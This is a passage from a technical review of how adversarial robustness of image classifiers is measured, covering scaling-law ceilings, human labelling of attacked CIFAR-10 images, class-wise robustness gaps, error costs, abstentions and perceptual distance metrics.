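N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

The fits showed that earlier leading networks were too large for the amount of data they used. A network less than a third the size of the previous leader, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one point. With more computation, the best network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unmodified images.

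The same fits predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what the best network used. This prediction extrapolates very far from one network design and one style of training, so the 90% is better read as a limit on this approach than on all approaches.

Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether people could do better. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network, and GPT-4 was a fourth rater. The people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25 percentage points lower than their accuracy on the same images without the attack. If people also got the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

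An image counted as valid if two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, 28% of those that fooled the network and 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network. The others showed no clear object of the labelled class.

So the usual perturbation budget sometimes changes what people see, but the exact ceiling is much less certain. Three researchers who know the project are a small and unusual sample. The attack also targeted the network rather than the people, so a search for images that fool people might find more. The close match between the human figure of 90.46% and the predicted 90% may also be a coincidence, since the first comes from people's mistakes and the second from extrapolating a training curve.

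Progress on the leaderboard has been slow since then. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed this network first in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, and the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models in *VanillaBench* all date from 2018 to 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomised defence under the version of AutoAttack designed for such defences. RobustBench excludes randomised defences, so this figure needs an independent test before it counts as a new record.

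### Agreement with people

If strong attacks on robust networks can also fool people, robust networks might be getting closer to human vision. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes a lecture audience that saw two attacked images, each perturbed by at most 8/255, along with a short list of classes. Most people mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model had. Fort suggests that such cases should perhaps not count as failures.

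Two images are weak evidence, and the defence had larger problems. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62% to 11% with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They obtained this result after correcting a bug in their first attack that had let changes exceed the budget. If people misread only about 7% of attacked images, as in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, such images would explain little of the drop.

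A larger experiment suggests that robust networks still differ from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet networks gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Ten people chose between the two answers for each image. Each of the four networks matched an individual's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other people matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

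The networks' average agreement with people had to be about 50%, the chance level, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them agreed with each person. But the four networks' AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%, and the more robust ones were no closer to people on these images. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the images. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

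Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the images varied in fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks confidently assigned a class to vast numbers of images that people would say did not belong to it. Part of that relationship may come from the method, because the noise needs only a tiny change before a vulnerable network classifies it confidently, so the resulting images stay almost as varied as the noise. A bounded test would miss these errors because it starts from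 test photographs.

### Classes hidden in the average

Robust accuracy also averages over classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) gives error rates for a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, which convert to these accuracies:

| Class | No attack | Under attack | Share of correct images that withstand the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 67.2% | 17.6% | 26% |
| All classes | 84.5% | 43.6% | 52% |
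| Car | 93.9% | 65.7% | 70% |

An attacker who can choose which class to attack may face much lower robustness than the average across classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose weakest class is "human".

Robustness often differs between classes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a gap between the most and least robust classes of 6 points on MNIST, at most 40 to 50 points on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, and up to 80 points among 12 ImageNet classes. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from adversarial training. *To be Robust or to be Fair* describes the differences under ordinary training as negligible, while *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* reports that models already show them after ordinary training and that adversarial training tends to widen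 them.

Some classes are harder to tell apart than others, so equal robust accuracy across classes may be unrealistic, but training can reduce the gap. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes a method that substantially raised robust accuracy for cats and deer and slightly lowered it for some of the stronger classes.

Reporting the weakest class beside the average requires no extra attacks. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images per class, the standard error for the cat class is about 1.2 points. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so the standard error can reach 7 points, and the lowest of 1,000 class scores will be low partly by chance.

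### Errors with unequal costs

Robust accuracy counts mistaking one animal for another the same as mistaking a pedestrian for empty road. The harm from an error can also depend on whether there was an attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a spam filter does more damage by hiding an important email than by letting one advertisement through.

Which model is better can depend on how harmful each kind of error is. In the PRBench example, if errors under attack and ordinary errors are equally harmful, adversarial training is worthwhile when attacks make up at least 19% of inputs. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 2%. If it is a tenth as harmful, the threshold rises to about 70%.

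A system may also detect an attack or decline to answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack changes images so much that they are easy to detect. If a system sends suspicious images to a person, many attacks that succeed in the benchmark might do no harm in practice. However, detection deserves credit only if the attack used in the test is also designed to evade detection.

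Abstentions should be scored separately from wrong answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 attacked images correctly. One gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30, while the other gets the remaining 40 wrong. If the penalty is 20 for a wrong answer and 1 for an abstention, their total penalties are 230 and 800. The comparison would change if the attacker only wanted to disrupt the service, because causing abstentions might then be the goal.

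Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, points out that if only the detector is scored, a model could score highly for rejecting unfamiliar images even if it gave random labels to every image it accepted. Spratling proposes one metric for unmodified, corrupted, attacked and unknown-class images, with the same rejection rule for all of them. This exposes a model that does well on attacked images by rejecting too many ordinary ones. Combining the results still requires deciding how much each kind of image should count.

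### Repairing the measure

One proposal is to replace the ℓp norm with a distance that matches human perception, which LPIPS is designed to approximate. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect version would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Such a distance would always place an image closer to others of its own class than to images of any other class. With one labelled example of each class, it could therefore be used to label every new image by its nearest example.

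Any practical perceptual distance will be wrong for some images, and an attacker can search for those images. A perceptual budget is also harder to interpret than an ℓ∞ one. Anyone can check an ℓ∞ limit by subtracting one image from the other, but an LPIPS limit depends on a particular trained network.

People can instead check the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid ones from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. This makes the gap between the network and people easier to interpret. However, the raters examined only images that the network got wrong, so removing some of them could only raise its score. If the attack had turned a cat into a dog and the network still answered "cat", the image stayed in the benchmark and counted as correct.

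Scoring models against new human labels for every attacked image, as Tramèr and colleagues did on MNIST, would catch both kinds of error, but it would require many raters and a rule for images on which they disagree. Each new model or attack produces different images, so people would have to repeat the labelling or label only a sample, which would increase the standard error.

Gilmer and colleagues prefer constraints taken from a real task, such as the add-only rule in the early attack on PDF detectors. They also praise a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed to resist the deliberate misspellings spammers were using. A test of this kind provides much more information about the system than an ℓp score does.

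Tests that allow changes beyond a bounded perturbation are harder to reproduce and compare. A rule such as "any picture that still clearly shows this person" has no simple formula, so an attack cannot easily project its candidates back into the permitted set, and a proof of robustness has no obvious starting point. A score for spam filters cannot be compared with one for road signs, and testers have to revise the permitted changes whenever attackers find new methods.
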